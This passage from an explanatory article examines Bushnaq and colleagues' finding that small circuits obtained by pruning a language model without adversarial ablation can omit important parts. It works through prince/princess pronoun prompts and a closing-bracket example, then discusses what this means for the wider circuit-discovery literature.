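On "The prince lost", the full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 parts, including 95 of the princess graph's 150 at the same positions. The two prompts differ in one word, and their graphs share 95 of 215 distinct parts, or 0.44. The shared parts include those for the verb but not those that carry femaleness, as one would hope. Other differences may come from the slightly lower penalty (0.05) or from the pruning itself, since the researchers don't report how many parts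 two runs on the same prompt would share.

Without adversarial ablation, the researchers again found six parts in two pathways. Each small graph contains a different piece of one shared pathway for handling the verb "lost". The princess graph has two parts in the third layer, and the prince graph has two in the first. In the large princess graph, the first-layer parts feed into the third-layer ones, and the researchers report that this pathway recurs in the large prince graph. Comparing only the small graphs would therefore wrongly suggest that the model treats "lost" differently in the two sentences.

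When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six prince parts, the model predicted "his". The four parts that carry gender in this graph are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something contradicts it. The experiment only weakly supports this, because they had selected the six parts for producing "his" and had removed everything that could indicate that "princess" is female. Their earlier ablation is better evidence, because removing one part from the otherwise intact model changed its prediction from "her" to "his".

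### How much of the circuit literature this affects

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem probably arises wherever researchers select parts of a network by masking without an adversary, which would include a large share of published work on circuits. In the post announcing the paper, they are more cautious, expressing "some doubt" about the faithfulness of what most other methods find. Those methods often ablate at random or with values from other prompts, or look for the largest set of nodes they can remove without changing the output.

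The argument for this is that a large graph offers many ways to cancel effects. If pruning can remove any combination of nodes, it can choose nodes that each matter but whose effects offset each other in just the way needed to produce the desired answer. About 600 parts can form roughly 60 trillion sets of six, so a small set that produces the right word is weak evidence about how the model produces it, as the nonsense rule in the sparse story model showed.

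The argument applies most directly to methods that train masks on the final output, such as the switches that Gao and colleagues used and the masks for Mondorf and colleagues' string operations. Wang and colleagues measured one path at a time, and most automated searches rank edges by their separate effects, so these methods are less likely to pick combinations whose effects happen to cancel. But the usual faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so it wouldn't reveal a cancellation that the search had included by accident.

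The evidence is also limited to a few predictions by one small model, and the researchers didn't try adversarial ablation on anyone else's circuit. A sound circuit might fail the test too, because an optimiser can exploit noise. VPD usually guards against this by reusing one ablation on many sequences, which isn't possible with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the optimiser control only the subcomponents that were important on the original prompt, and set the rest at random.

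This restriction may not be enough, because the optimiser still controls several hundred parts, and their tiny effects could add up, as in the earlier example of 100 cancelling pairs. So a collapse under adversarial ablation doesn't prove that the small graph omits a specific computation. Running the same optimiser on a circuit known to be complete, such as one in a model compiled from a written program, would show how much damage noise alone can do.

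The bracket example provides evidence that avoids this difficulty. The large graph contains five parts that write the output of the second layer's attention at "v". Bushnaq and colleagues removed these parts in three settings and recorded the probability of the closing bracket:

| Setting | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| 158-part graph, adversarial ablation of the rest | – | 0.021 |
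| 158-part graph, each part multiplied by its importance | – | about 1.000 |

The five parts look useless in the third setting, but the full model depends on them. The full-model test used no optimiser, so noise that an adversary exploits can't explain the result. This is only one example, but it shows that plain ablation can miss very important parts.

### Reading 150 parts

The 150 parts are a small fraction of the model's 9,972 subcomponents in use, but probably about a quarter of those it uses on these three words. Six parts form 15 pairs and 150 form 11,175, so checking how all the parts interact would take far more work in the larger graph. Bushnaq and colleagues follow only the strongest links in that graph and don't attempt to understand all of it. Those links lead to almost the same parts as the 6-part graph contains.

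The small graph is therefore a fairly good guide to the largest positive contributions. The mistake is to treat those contributions as the whole computation, and a readable summary makes this mistake more likely. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account from the company where four of the eight researchers work, shows a graph for this prompt but describes only the two pathways and attributes the prediction to their combination. It doesn't mention how many parts the graph has or that six of them fail under adversarial ablation.

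Some of the 150 parts may be easy to group. In the bracket graph, most parts seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols, and the researchers describe eight parts of one matrix in a single sentence. Other parts may have little to do with the predicted word. One part of the last layer's attention output appears to matter mainly because it sets the usual size of the activations. Removing it essentially destroys the bracket prediction, while removing the other output parts in that layer only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Researchers could explain a part like this once and reuse the explanation for other prompts.

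How many of the remaining parts someone needs to understand depends on their goal. One part is enough to change "her" to "his". To predict the effect of an edit elsewhere in the model, they also need to understand the parts that suppress other words, because the edit might disable them. The same parts are needed to combine explanations of different prompts under the union condition, because parts from another prompt could promote a word that nothing in the 6-part graph suppresses.

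Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importance values with a sliding scale. A network would predict how accurate a description has to be before it must include each subcomponent. A reader could then get a description with six parts or 150 from the same decomposition, along with an estimate of how much less accurate the shorter one is. They haven't built this yet. The measure of accuracy would also have to include performance under some form of adversarial ablation, since the 6-part graph appears to lose no accuracy on the ordinary test.
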